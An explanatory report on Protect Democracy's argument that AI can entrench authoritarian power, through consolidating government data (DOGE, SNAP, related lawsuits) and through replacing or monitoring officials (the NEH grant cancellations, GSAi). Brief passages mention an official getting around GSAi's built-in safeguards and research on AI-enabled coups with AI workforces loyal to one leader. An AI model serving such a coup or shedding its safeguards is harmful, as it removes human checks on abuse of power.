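# Protect Democracy's analysis of AI as an instrument of authoritarian power

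## What Protect Democracy is and why it treats AI as a question of power

Protect Democracy is a United States nonprofit that uses lawsuits, policy work and software to oppose what it regards as authoritarian uses of government power. Former government lawyers started it at the beginning of Donald Trump's first term. Most of its work concerns elections, presidential power and the rule of law, but it now also works on artificial intelligence. The group argues that AI can help a government entrench itself, mainly by combining records held by separate bodies into a single tool for watching and targeting people, and by replacing the officials and procedures that slow down an abusive order. Both worries are about a leader giving bad orders that AI could make easier to carry out, and they apply even if AI systems stay under human control.

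### A group of former government lawyers

Protect Democracy says it was founded in early 2017 by former senior officials of the Justice Department and the White House Counsel's Office. Its co-founders Ian Bassin and Justin Florence both worked in the Counsel's Office under Barack Obama. Ball (2020) reports in *Trench Lawfare*, a Time magazine profile of the group, that the two consulted scholars of authoritarianism abroad, half hoping to hear that they were overreacting, but the scholars shared their worry.

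Bassin's old job helps explain why the group cares so much about procedure. He advised officials on binders of rules that each administration had passed to the next since the 1950s. Many of these rules were customs with no legal force, so they held only as long as White House staff knew them and cared about following them. One memo, from the Carter years, set out when and how staff could contact the Justice Department, so that politics would not appear to steer law enforcement. In February 2017, Trump's chief of staff asked the FBI to publicly refute a newspaper story about Trump's associates, and the White House openly acknowledged the contact.

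Protect Democracy calls itself nonpartisan, and its *About Us* page describes a staff of more than 100 that includes conservatives, moderates and progressives. Ball found that most of the early hires were liberals and that the group had struggled to establish an identity beyond those roots. But it had also hired a former Republican Senate staffer and a former consultant to the Koch brothers' political network, and one of its donors, the investor Seth Klarman, had been the largest Republican donor in New England before Trump. Stuart Gerson, a senior Justice Department lawyer under George H. W. Bush, worked with the group against Trump's border wall even though he believed a president should have sweeping control of the executive branch. The group's cross-partisan claim therefore has some support in its people and principles, but less in its choice of targets, since most of the cases Ball describes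 concern one president.

Protect Democracy is two sister organisations. One does research, public education and litigation and can take tax-deductible gifts, while the other has more freedom to lobby. By late October 2026, Protect Democracy had, by its own count, filed more than 100 lawsuits. It also claims "dozens of victories", a looser category than judgments won.

One of Protect Democracy's early suits concerned personal data. In 2017 Trump created a commission to investigate alleged voter fraud, and it asked the states for their voter records. According to Ball, Protect Democracy and other groups sued over what she calls a technicality, the administration's failure to follow the Paperwork Reduction Act. She says Protect Democracy also told states that they did not have to hand over the data. The commission closed within a few months, though Ball does not say the suit was the reason.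 The group held up a large collection of records by finding a procedural requirement that the government had skipped.

### The seven tactics

The theory behind this work predates the group's interest in AI. Dresden, Baird and Raderstorf (2022), in *The Authoritarian Playbook*, a Protect Democracy guide for journalists, argue that the typical way for a democracy to die has changed. Before the 1990s it was usually a coup, which a newspaper could date to the day. Since then elected leaders have more often cut away the limits on their power a slice at a time, which the guide calls "salami tactics". It sees this pattern in Hungary, Turkey, Venezuela and India, among others, and in the United States. Seven tactics recur:

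- politicising independent institutions
- spreading disinformation
- aggrandising executive power and weakening checks on it
- quashing criticism or dissent
- targeting vulnerable communities
- corrupting elections
- stoking violence

Ordinary politicians use milder versions of several of these tactics, so the guide gives reporters three questions. How far does an action depart from modern precedent? To what degree is the tactic present? Does it put the democratic system as a whole at risk? Fair-minded people could answer these questions differently.

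AI was a late addition to this theory. *The Authoritarian Playbook for 2025* (Carpenter, Newland and colleagues, 2024) applied the seven tactics to Trump's campaign promises and identified six threats for a second term, including pardons for allies, investigations of critics and the use of the military at home. None of the six was about AI. When the group wrote about generative AI and elections in 2023, it expected the technology to make existing threats worse but not to add "qualitatively new" ones.

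Protect Democracy still sees AI as an amplifier, but it now applies that idea well beyond election campaigns. *Technology, data & democracy* names propaganda and the tracking and surveillance of Americans as two uses of technology that strengthen the core tactics. Propaganda is on the list of seven, under disinformation. Surveillance is not on the list, and it fits better as a means to two tactics that are, quashing dissent and targeting vulnerable groups, because a government must find its critics or the members of a community before it can punish them or single them out. The group also argues that a leader could use AI as a pretext for removing officials, an argument that belongs with the growth of executive power. Protect Democracy does not claim that AI drives all seven tactics equally.

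The group also scores the tactics in its Authoritarian Action Watch. In late October 2026 it rated six of the seven "rapidly escalating" and the seventh, disinformation, "escalating". These are Protect Democracy's own ratings, and it is suing the government it rates. The *Threat Tracker* places each tactic on a seven-level scale from improving to worsening and gives a written reason, usually a recent event. In July 2026, for example, the reason given for "politicising independent institutions" was a Supreme Court ruling of 29 June that let presidents dismiss the heads of many independent agencies without cause.

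The scale tracks how fast the use and effectiveness of a tactic are changing, so a high score means rapid deterioration but is a poor measure of how much democracy is left. The overall rating was 6 in July, and Protect Democracy's *Authoritarian Action Watch Threat Tracker* showed a 5 on 17 September.

Bright Line Watch, a research consortium, independently measures the level of American democracy by regularly asking political scientists to rate it from 0 to 100. Its *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* reports that the average rating stayed between 60 and 70 across 23 surveys under Trump and Joe Biden, then fell to 53 by April 2025 and was 54 that September. Another survey, covered in The New Republic's *A Shocking Third Report Gives U.S. Democracy Another Terrible Score*, put the average at 57, compared with 67 in December 2024. The experts thus agree with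 Protect Democracy that something large happened, but their ratings show a steep drop followed by a plateau, while Protect Democracy rates six tactics as still escalating rapidly. Both may be right, since the scores of 53 and 54 are from 2025 and Protect Democracy's ratings are from 2026.

### The AI lab and its two-sided position

Protect Democracy's AI programme is the AI for Democracy Action Lab. The lab helps other organisations build civic tools that use AI, and develops policy against what Protect Democracy calls AI-enhanced threats to democracy. A 2026 job notice, *Tech Policy Strategist (AI for Democracy Action Lab)*, lists domestic mass surveillance, data aggregation, the security of election systems and ways of showing where synthetic content came from among the lab's policy priorities. It also lists earlier advocacy, including support for the AI company Anthropic in its dispute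 with the Pentagon. Nicole Schneidman, a lawyer who once led a partnerships team at Facebook, heads Protect Democracy's technology and data governance team.

Protect Democracy expects AI to cause disruption in three areas, one of which is surveillance and security. AI can process enormous amounts of information almost instantly, and a government could use that capacity to monitor a whole population through facial recognition, or to monitor the communications of a particular community. The same capacity can be used to find weak points in computer systems and help protect those systems.

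Another area is information and trust, where the group fears that propaganda, deepfakes and low-cost synthetic content will gradually weaken the shared sense of reality that democracy needs.

The remaining area is the consolidation of power in government. Protect Democracy argues that a president cannot impose a repressive programme with a single directive, because procedures stand in the way and a long chain of people has to carry out the order. It concedes that these obstacles are "far from a fail safe". A leader could remove both as "inefficient", on the pretext that AI can do the work. The group also thinks that AI could strengthen the officials in the chain by helping them digest information and make careful decisions.

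The argument about entrenchment rests on surveillance and consolidation, because both concern what the state itself can do to people. Disinformation differs because anyone with a computer can produce it. It was also the tactic escalating least in the October ratings.

Protect Democracy sees potential benefits as well as dangers in each area. It calls for a "two-pronged approach" of restraining the uses of technology that speed a slide into autocracy and promoting those that renew democracy. In the longer term, it wants technology and data to be subject to a system of checks and balances, like other forms of power. Neither an outright ban on government AI nor leaving the matter to the market would fit this view.

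The group's own example is VoteShield, a platform that uses AI to review public voter registration databases for unusual changes. A batch of improper removals, for instance, could keep eligible people from voting, and an early warning gives someone the chance to correct it. The lab also analyses the files that election offices produce as they process postal ballots.

Protect Democracy's VoteShield software searches voter rolls, a large set of records about named people, for anything that looks odd. This is close to what the group fears a government might do with all other records. Its objection therefore has to rest on the conditions of the search rather than on pattern-finding itself. VoteShield uses voter files that are already public and looks for suspicious changes, not suspicious people, and Protect Democracy cannot arrest anyone or stop a benefit payment. A federal database that joined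 tax, health and welfare records would differ on every one of those points.

### DOGE, the Privacy Act and two amendments

The Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, made this fear concrete. The Trump administration set it up in January 2025 to cut spending and modernise government technology, with the businessman Elon Musk as its public face. Despite the name, Congress had not created it as a department. From early 2025 its staff sought access to agency databases, including tax and Social Security records, saying they were looking for fraud and waste. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI State is a Surveillance State*, doubted that reason, arguing that a statistical anomaly can start a fraud investigation but cannot settle one. He also pointed to errors in DOGE's accounts of its savings, such as an $8 million contract that it listed at $8 billion.

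Much of the argument over DOGE's access concerned the Privacy Act of 1974, a law from the early years of government computing. Before it passed, a committee at the Department of Health, Education and Welfare studied how automated record-keeping might affect citizens. According to Salvaggio, the members began with some enthusiasm for computers but lost it as they looked at real cases. They worried that officials could combine personal data from different records into a dossier on an individual, though they were reassured that no existing system could do this on a large scale. They also saw that it would be harder to stop people with authorised access from using it for unauthorised purposes than to keep intruders out.

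The committee's principles shaped the Act, which Congress passed in the months after Richard Nixon resigned over Watergate, when abuse of government files was fresh in the public mind. The Act covers federal agencies and the records they keep on citizens and permanent residents. An agency must publish a system of records notice listing the records it keeps and who may receive them. It should collect only what it needs for a lawful purpose, and people can generally see their own records and ask for corrections. Above all, an agency may not disclose a record without the person's written consent unless an exception applies.

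Salvaggio's description of the result as firewalls between agencies is a little strong, because the Act has exceptions. One lets officials within an agency use records that they need for their duties. Another allows "routine uses", in which an agency shares a record for a purpose compatible with the one it was collected for, if the agency has announced the use beforehand. Many disputes under the Act depend on whether officials needed the data, or whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one.

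The First and Fourth Amendments to the US Constitution supplement the Privacy Act, and Protect Democracy says that AI policy should respect both. The First Amendment stops the government from restricting speech, the press, religion, peaceful assembly and petitions to the authorities. It matters for surveillance because a government can discourage speech without banning it. Salvaggio worries that people will keep their opinions to themselves if they expect to be audited or lose a benefit for expressing them. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and often requires the police to persuade a judge that they have good grounds before they search. Both amendments bind the government, not private companies. The Fourth Amendment applies much more clearly to an officer searching a home than to an analyst querying files the government already holds. It is far from clear that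 such a query counts as a search at all, so much of the protection depends on the Privacy Act.

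## How joined government records could be used to watch and target people

Protect Democracy's argument about data consolidation, the joining of records that different bodies collected for different purposes, has five steps. People give information to one office for one purpose, a different agency demands it, officials join it to other records, AI makes the combined records easy to search, and someone in power uses them to pick out individuals or groups. The food-aid programme SNAP is a good example because court filings document the first two steps closely, though there is less evidence for the later ones.

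### From a food-aid application to a federal file

States take SNAP applications, decide who qualifies and keep the records, while the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) supervises. Abby Leibman, head of the anti-hunger group MAZON, says in Protect Democracy's *USDA sued for illegally demanding for personal information* (2025) that people give their personal information on the promise that the government will use it only for food assistance.

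On 20 March 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14243, "Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos", which told agency heads to secure "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal money. On 6 May USDA wrote to the states and, according to Protect Democracy, asked for the Social Security numbers, addresses and other sensitive details of everyone on SNAP's records since 1 January 2020, and warned that it might withhold funds from a state that refused. USDA also pressed the companies that process SNAP payments for the states. One of them, Fidelity Information Services, agreed to comply and asked its state clients for written consent by 14 May.

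The joining of records is only partly documented. In June USDA published a system of records notice listing "routine uses" for which it could share SNAP data. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Pallek v. Rollins* case page, these included disclosure over a "violation or potential violation of law" and help for other agencies investigating fraud, waste or abuse in any federal benefits programme. The notice gave USDA broad permission to share the data, but it is not proof that USDA did so. Protect Democracy's *Protecting SNAP beneficiaries from government overreach* (2025) relies on news reports for evidence of an actual merged database. Those reports said that DOGE staff and the data company Palantir were combining Social Security, tax and health records for immigration enforcement.

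The last two steps, AI search and the singling out of people, are predictions in the case of SNAP. Protect Democracy argues that states hold unusually detailed records, and that if they surrender them the federal government could:

- track people with autism or other disabilities
- use state voter data for sophisticated voter suppression
- target people through schools on political grounds, using children's class schedules and disciplinary records
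- follow individuals' precise locations with licence plate readers
- draw up lists of people by gender identity or sexual orientation

Some data collection relevant to two of the five items has already begun. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has expressed interest in a national autism registry and has begun compiling Medicaid and Medicare data for a platform that tracks autism diagnoses. Starting in May 2025, the Justice Department asked at least 40 states for their voter registration lists, by the group's count. Trump's 2017 voter-fraud commission had sought similar records. However, holding voter rolls does not amount to suppressing votes, and a database of diagnoses might serve ordinary medical research. The other three items are possibilities the group inferred from the records states hold.

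Stronger evidence of misuse comes from a lawsuit brought by other lawyers over Social Security data. The Fourth Circuit's *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (2026) records a series of admissions that the government made after the appeal hearing. The government said that DOGE had used an unauthorised outside server to share Social Security data, and that members of its team may have agreed to give data to a political advocacy group that wanted to find evidence of voter fraud and "overturn election results in certain States". The judges called the admissions alarming but left them for the trial court, because in an appeal of this kind they review only the evidence that the trial judge had when she ruled. The possible agreement shows how data obtained in the name of efficiency could end up serving a partisan purpose, though it does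 not show that anyone used the data against a voter.

### The government's reasons for wanting the data

The government has a serious case for crossing these boundaries. Federal money pays for SNAP benefits, and USDA is responsible for checking how well the states run the programme. A state that sees only its own files will struggle to notice when someone is also claiming benefits in a neighbouring state, and it may not look very hard when the money is federal. Investigators also can't ask only for the records of people who cheat, because they need the records to find out who those people are. The same reasoning applies to law enforcement more broadly. If one agency's files contain evidence of a crime, it seems odd to forbid that agency to share it with another.

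DOGE's work had a similar rationale. In *American Federation of Teachers v. Scott Bessent* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland quotes a Treasury plan for the DOGE team to visit for four to six weeks. The team would learn how federal payments work and look for ways to advance "payment integrity and fraud reduction goals", which are normal aims for a treasury.

However, this case supports some uses of the data much better than others. Looking for duplicate claims takes a few identifying details and a rule against using them for anything else, not a notice that lets USDA pass records on over any potential violation of law. Protect Democracy calls fraud and immigration enforcement a "pretext", a claim about motive that the documents cannot settle. It is easier to show that the notice permits more than its stated aim requires.

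### *American Federation of Teachers v. Bessent*

In February 2025, before the SNAP demand, Protect Democracy and other lawyers sued the Treasury, the Education Department and the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, over access to federal databases. They represented five unions and membership organisations and six military veterans. Protect Democracy's *Stopping the illegal exposure of America's personal data* (2025) calls the case *International Association of Machinists and Aerospace Workers v. United States Department of the Treasury*, while the courts call it *American Federation of Teachers v. Bessent*.

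The plaintiffs sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside unlawful agency actions. They said the agencies had broken the Privacy Act by opening their records to DOGE staff who had no proper need for them. The records held Social Security numbers, bank details, tax information and personnel histories. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, the personnel office gave several political appointees "super user permissions" on its federal jobs system on the day Trump took office. On 24 March Judge Deborah Boardman found that the plaintiffs would probably win and issued a preliminary injunction, which barred the three agencies from disclosing the plaintiffs' and their members' personal information to DOGE staff while the case proceeded.

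The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and nearby states, suspended the order in April. On 12 August a three-judge panel threw it out by two votes to one. Writing for the majority in *American Federation of Teachers v. Scott Bessent* (2025), Judge Julius Richardson doubted that the plaintiffs had standing, the right to sue, which requires a concrete injury like those that courts have traditionally recognised. The plaintiffs compared their injury to "intrusion upon seclusion", the wrong that a private detective commits by peering through someone's window. Richardson thought that the harm in such cases comes from knowing that a snoop has singled you out. Each plaintiff's record was one row among many millions, and none alleged that anyone had looked at it.

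He also thought the plaintiffs would struggle to show a breach of the Privacy Act, which has an exception for officials who need a record for their duties. He asked readers to imagine a consultant hired to make a library more efficient. She may need the borrower database, the shelving logs or the accounts, but she cannot say which until she has looked around. By that reasoning, DOGE needed broad access because its duties were very broad. This is a good argument for letting someone inspect a system, but a weaker one for letting them read identifiable records, since a consultant can usually find out why the check-out desk is slow without learning who borrowed what. It also sets no obvious limit, because a president could widen access to any file by writing a vaguer job description.

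The majority multiplied the plaintiffs' chances of winning on each of these questions instead of deciding any of them for certain. A plaintiff that must win all five of five independent issues, with a 75% chance on each, has an overall chance of 0.75⁵, or about 24%. Judge Robert King dissented. He described DOGE's access as "apparently unnecessary", said that Boardman had properly examined each issue in turn, and accused his colleagues of inventing a higher standard. In an October 2025 Fourth Circuit order, he also set out the plaintiffs' complaint that the arithmetic would reward defendants for raising as many issues as possible, however weak.

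In the Social Security case, the full Fourth Circuit agreed with King on much of this. On 10 April 2026, nine of its fifteen judges rejected both the multiplication and the panel's view of standing. Judge Toby Heytens, writing for the court, compared DOGE to a janitor whom a psychiatrist allows to read a patient's private journal. In his view, the patient suffers a real injury even though the janitor works in the same office and the psychiatrist was entitled to read the journal. He also saw no reason why invading the privacy of millions of people should be less of a wrong than invading one person's.

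Yet the plaintiffs in that case lost their injunction too. Heytens and two colleagues thought that damages, or a later order to destroy the data, could repair the harm. Six other judges agreed with the result but not with Heytens's view of standing, and they gave weight to an earlier Supreme Court order that had let DOGE keep its access during the appeal. Another six dissented. The court left the panel's reasoning about which officials need a record intact, so government lawyers can still use the library consultant example.

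Later that month, the court declined to rehear the teachers' case (Harrison, 2026, *4th Circ. Won't Rehear Spat Over DOGE's Agency Data Access*). Protect Democracy's clients are therefore without an injunction, although the full court has rejected the panel's main reason for doubting that they could sue. Neither appeal finally decided whether DOGE's access was lawful. Other courts have disagreed on whether such cases can go forward. In March 2026, one Washington judge ended a similar suit, ruling that giving DOGE access was not a "final agency action" (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *DOGE Defeats Unions' Bid to Deny Access to Treasury Payment Data*). The day before, another judge had let federal employees pursue Privacy Act claims.

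### *Pallek v. Rollins*

The SNAP suit took a different approach because the data had not yet left the states. On 22 May 2025, four SNAP recipients, MAZON and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) sued USDA, with Protect Democracy among their lawyers. They said the department had skipped steps that the Privacy Act and the Paperwork Reduction Act require before the government collects such information. Groups had also used the Paperwork Reduction Act against the 2017 voter commission.

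The legal challenge worked at first. USDA told the court it would not transfer any data until it published a system of records notice and took other steps, and the plaintiffs withdrew their emergency motion on 2 June. Protect Democracy announced that the administration had backed off. Diana Ramos, one of the plaintiffs, was more cautious in a statement published by EPIC, saying she was relieved "even if it's only temporary relief".

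USDA published its notice on 23 June and then renewed the demand. The plaintiffs amended their complaint to argue that USDA had denied the public a meaningful chance to comment and that two of the routine uses broke the law governing SNAP. They asked for another emergency order, which Judge Jia Cobb refused on 23 July. Both sides then asked her to decide the whole case, and they finished their written arguments in September. The docket on the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse page lists no ruling on those requests. It ends on 29 June 2026 with an agreement to drop the case, and gives no reason. The suit delayed the demand by some weeks and forced USDA to disclose what it planned to do with the data, but it produced no judgment on whether the demand was legal.

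A coalition of more than 20 states and the District of Columbia had more success in court in California. Judge Maxine Chesney barred USDA from denying them SNAP funding for refusing to hand over the data, according to the *Notice of Supplemental Authority* that the Pallek plaintiffs filed in October 2025. She broadened the order in February 2026. Law360's *State of California et al v. United States Department of Agriculture* reports that she found the states would probably succeed in showing that the renewed demand was unlawful.

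Her order protects states that want to refuse, but not SNAP households in states willing to comply, so the safety of a person's SNAP file now depends a good deal on where they live. Protect Democracy says that some states outside the coalition have begun to send their data. Washington State also blocked access to the data through contractors. Lynnwood Times' *SNAP vendor agrees to not disclose SNAP recipient data to USDA* reports that in May 2026 the state's attorney general secured an agreement with Fidelity Information Services covering more than a million residents.

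### What cases about access show about AI

Neither of Protect Democracy's two lawsuits depended on claims about AI. The closest connection is a line on the group's page about the teachers' case, which says that DOGE was "reportedly" sending sensitive Education Department data to outside AI systems for analysis. The judges argued about who may access a database, what counts as an injury and when a court should step in. Even if everything the plaintiffs said is true, it doesn't establish whether AI makes these records more dangerous.

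AI does undermine one of Richardson's reasons, though. He took comfort in the size of the databases because nobody had examined any particular plaintiff's row. That is reassuring when people have to read the files, but software can read every row. Ordinary database software has done this for decades, and it can list all the SNAP recipients in one postcode without a language model. AI adds the ability to match records that share no common identifier, interpret free text such as a school's disciplinary notes, and answer questions that an official types in plain English. The committee behind the Privacy Act could rely to some extent on the limits of the computers of its day, but those limits no longer apply.

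The court cases support the early part of the argument, but the part about AI depends on other evidence. Protect Democracy would still have a good objection to consolidation without the AI claim, because a hostile official could do most of what is on its list with a joined database and a simple search box.

### Whether AI could find the right people

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, doubt that AI surveillance works as well as its critics fear. They accept that it can chill speech and help a regime identify opponents, but they dispute the stronger claim that a government can use it to predict trouble across a whole population. Any such system needs a threshold for calling someone "risky", which creates what they call the autocrat's calibration dilemma. A low threshold sweeps up innocent people and provokes a backlash, while a high one misses real opponents.

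The problem is worst when what the system looks for is rare. Suppose a system scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats, and correctly classifies 99% of both the threats and the innocent people. It will probably catch all or nearly all of the ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is a threat. A system that wrongly flagged only one innocent person in a million would raise about one false alarm, so Anastasopoulos and Lian slightly overstate the case when they say that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. But they also point out that people change their behaviour once they learn what the system looks for, and that officials distort the data to please their superiors, which suggests that nobody can predict political behaviour that accurately.

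Anastasopoulos and Lian take their main example from China's covid health codes, which sorted people into green, yellow and red and could confine those marked red to their homes. Wrongly coded people had no workable way to appeal, and anger grew until protests spread in late 2022 and the government abruptly dropped the main controls. They also describe a "panopticon bluff", in which people obey a regime because it seems to see everything, until they notice how much it misses. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates never know when a guard is watching.

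Most of Protect Democracy's list does not depend on prediction, so this strong objection applies to only one version of the fear. To find people with an autism diagnosis, or everyone who receives food aid, an official looks up a fact already in the file. Anastasopoulos and Lian themselves say that AI is much more reliable at identifying people the state is already targeting than at finding unknown suspects. A leader who wants to punish a known critic can search the joined records under that person's name for an unpaid tax bill or a mistake on a benefits form, and almost everyone's records contain some problem of this kind.

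It is also harder for people to adapt to surveillance that uses administrative records. A protester can wear a mask or leave a phone at home, but cannot take back a tax return that has already been filed. Someone could stay out of the SNAP database by not applying, but would then go without food assistance.

False alarms may be a reason for more worry. The calibration argument treats errors as a problem for the regime, but they first harm the people the system wrongly flags. If very few registered voters are ineligible, a search of the rolls for ineligible voters could easily flag mostly eligible ones, even if honest officials ran it. A dishonest official may not care about accuracy. Anastasopoulos and Lian recount that officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' health codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. They rightly present this as a failure that discredited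 the system, but the system also gave the officials a way to stop people they had already chosen to target.

Lian (2026) points out in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that even with a perfectly accurate list, someone still has to make the arrest or cut off the benefit, and that person can refuse.

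## How AI could remove the officials and procedures that slow a leader down

Protect Democracy's other main argument depends on officials' power to refuse. A leader needs a chain of people to carry out an order, and must also get through the required notices, reviews and sign-offs that slow an official action and let outsiders see it. If AI became the excuse for removing both the people and the procedures, a single directive might be enough for the leader to act.

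The argument needs four premises, which Protect Democracy does not list separately:

- officials resist bad orders often enough to matter
- AI can do their work
- AI would obey where they would not
- no new check takes the place of the old ones

### The chain of people

The more people an order needs, the more likely it is that someone will refuse or leak it. If an order needs ten people, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing or leaking it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A leader can replace someone who refuses but cannot take back a leak.

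*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025), a lecture by a law professor who once worked at the Justice Department, describes a federal bureaucracy that is very hard to govern. Civil servants can stall or misread an order, and many don't know what the president wants. Much of this has nothing to do with conscience, and it obstructs good orders as well as bad ones. Schneier on Security's *It’s Time to Worry About DOGE’s AI Plans* (2025) compares officials to ballast because their numbers and continuity steady the government whatever their opinions.

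Officials also help abusive leaders. The New York Times' *Actually, Democracy Dies in H.R* (2026) covers research on how mediocre employees keep would-be authoritarians in power. A leader can also weaken officials' resistance without AI. Garrison (2026), a student writing for a course on democratic erosion, describes a February 2026 rule that lets the government reclassify tens of thousands of federal jobs as "policy-influencing" and strip them of civil service protections.

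### The cancelled humanities grants

A chatbot took the place of official judgment when the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), worth over $100 million, in early April 2025. A federal judge in New York reconstructed the process from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony in the ruling *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026).

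Normally, outside experts review an NEH grant application, staff make a recommendation, a council of private citizens advises, and the chair decides. The NEH rarely terminated grants, and one senior official could recall only "a couple" of terminations in about two decades.

After Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), NEH staff rated the grants made under Biden by how closely they related to DEI and similar themes. Two DOGE employees in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over, with no experience in government or in awarding grants. Fox used ChatGPT to look for more grants to cancel among those the staff had marked "not applicable". He submitted 1,162 grant descriptions, according to the American Historical Association's *Important Win in NEH Lawsuit*.

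Fox gave ChatGPT a short description of each project from a spreadsheet, without the application or the expert reviews. He asked whether the project related "at all" to DEI and wanted a yes or no with an explanation of under 120 characters. He did not define DEI. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes and for a project to recover ancient Jewish texts. Fox combined the answers with the staff's ratings to make the final lists.

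Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chair, saw the lists but did not know that ChatGPT had written the explanations. He objected by email that some explanations identified no DEI content and asked DOGE to let those projects continue, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. DOGE staff wrote the termination letters, typed McDonald's name at the bottom with his permission and sent them from an address outside the agency. Only about 40 of the Biden-era grants survived.

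The letter gave grantees little to contest. It cited the president's agenda, did not mention ChatGPT, and offered an email address for "only urgent questions" but no appeal. Grantees had to sue. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which showed how anyone had chosen the grants. The use of ChatGPT came out after McMahon ordered a fuller search, which produced about 3,700 more documents.

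On 7 May 2026 she ruled that the cancellations violated the First Amendment and the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* quotes her as adding that using AI "neither excuses presumptively unconstitutional conduct" nor leaves the government free to engage in it. She ordered the government to withdraw the letters but did not require it to pay the grants immediately. An earlier order had stopped the government from spending the money elsewhere, but grantees still waited 13 months for a final ruling, and some of their projects had been due to finish by then.

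Protect Democracy does not mention this case in its description of the AI lab or its overview of technology policy, so the comparison with its argument is not the group's own. The case partly supports the argument. Cavanaugh testified that DOGE worked quickly to stop government employees "dragging their feet on cancellations", so he at least saw officials as an obstacle. ChatGPT also helped DOGE extend the list beyond where the staff had stopped.

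But the staff had already helped draw up a list of grants for possible termination, and McDonald let DOGE use his name. Some grants without a DEI label also lost their funding, only because the Biden administration had awarded them. The power of two DOGE employees to overrule the agency's head mattered more than ChatGPT's output.

### Whether AI can do the work and would obey

ChatGPT did this work badly, but the mistakes did not get in DOGE's way, because cancelling nearly everything takes much less expertise than choosing good research. Tech Policy Press' *Anatomy of an AI Coup* argues that AI is best at producing justifications. Once someone claims that "AI can do it", people discuss how the AI would work and forget to ask whether the officials should go. A leader who wants a function to stop therefore needs only a weak version of the second premise, which is that enough people believe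 for long enough that AI can do the work.

An engineer's account of an AI tool at the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles property and purchasing for the federal government, offers similar evidence. In *On GSAi*, Skinner (2025) describes how he and his colleagues began work in late 2023 on an "AI sandbox", where federal software developers could safely test whether AI was useful to them. DOGE fired him and released the tool to the whole agency as GSAi. The Revolving Door Project's *Agency Breakdown General Services Administration* (2026) records that DOGE dismantled 18F, a GSA office that built government websites, on 2 March 2025 and launched the chatbot five days later. Fortune (2025) reported that a pilot grew from about 150 workers to some 1,500.

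At a demonstration that month, GSA's acting head asked the tool to write a website. It produced a page headed "Welcome to Our Company" that did not comply with federal law. Skinner concluded that the tool could not do his job, and he doubted that DOGE meant it to. He thought DOGE wanted the work to end. He also suspected a plan to remove people from decisions about government contracts, which is much closer to Protect Democracy's fear. He acknowledged that he might be wrong about the motives.

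The demonstration is weak evidence of what AI can do now, because models have improved greatly since March 2025. GSA describes services on its newer platform, USAi, that draft procurement language and acquisition strategies and correct errors in data. The second premise is now fairly plausible for paperwork, but much less so for programmes that need someone to visit people in person.

In early 2026, Skinner returned to the subject in an essay for the Freedom of the Press Foundation that bears on whether AI would obey. He says his team built safeguards against data consolidation into the tool. He also says that DOGE fired the people who made it and then rolled out a version across the government, including at the Department of Homeland Security. He adds that in January the head of the federal cybersecurity agency got around the safeguards with sensitive documents. He doesn't explain how the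 safeguards worked or how many of them survived in DOGE's version. But if he is right, developers can build a kind of refusal into software, though it lasts only as long as the people in charge leave it in place and use that software.

The NEH staff's ratings show that Skinner is too generous in claiming, in the same essay, that legitimate civil servants would have refused to compile a list of "woke" grants. Still, software only has to be more obedient than the few officials who would have objected. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn that leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to them alone. A company can build a model that refuses some requests, but Rozenshtein points out that Meta cannot stop the government from using its Llama models in ways the company dislikes, because anyone can download and run them.

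### Watching officials instead of replacing them

A leader could get much the same result without dismissing anyone. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that officials can resist abuses of power because politicians cannot fully observe what they think or do. States are now collecting more data on their own staff and, as in the consolidation argument, AI can merge and analyse records once held in separate systems. A leader could then find and punish the officials who stall or leak.

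In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Gunitsky (2026) also distinguishes monitoring subordinates from replacing them. Dictators have usually had to choose loyal people over able ones, because an able subordinate is more dangerous if disloyal. AI monitoring could ease that problem by flagging things like a change in a local official's spending or meetings, without relying on informants who have their own interests.

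Monitoring officials does not depend on the second or third premise, because the AI does not do their jobs. False alarms are also less of a problem than they are in predicting unrest across a whole population, because foot-dragging is probably far more common than rebellion. Suppose 100 officials in an agency of 1,000 are stalling, and a system classifies 90% of both groups correctly. It flags 90 stallers and 90 loyal officials, so half of its accusations are correct. That error rate would be unacceptable in a disciplinary hearing, but the accusations might still frighten the other officials into obeying.

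There are signs, but no proof, that this is happening in the United States. The Revolving Door Project cites a news report from February 2025 that GSA staff were told to expect the agency to halve its workforce and closely watch those who stayed. According to Rozenshtein, DOGE used a Llama model to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering deferred resignation, and later used AI to judge whether their work was "mission critical" based on their lists of weekly accomplishments. He infers that the same technology could assess loyalty or dissent. Jacobin's *Is Palantir Under Contract to Surveil the Federal Workforce?* (2026) raises a similar worry about a contract to help the Agriculture Department bring staff back to the office, but a contract for assigning desks is weak evidence of loyalty testing.

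### A president in every decision

Rozenshtein goes further and imagines AI putting the president's preferences into the daily work of every agency. He describes five ways AI could concentrate presidential power. Three of them (permanent emergencies, a flood of government messaging and secret national security systems) relate only indirectly to control of the agencies.

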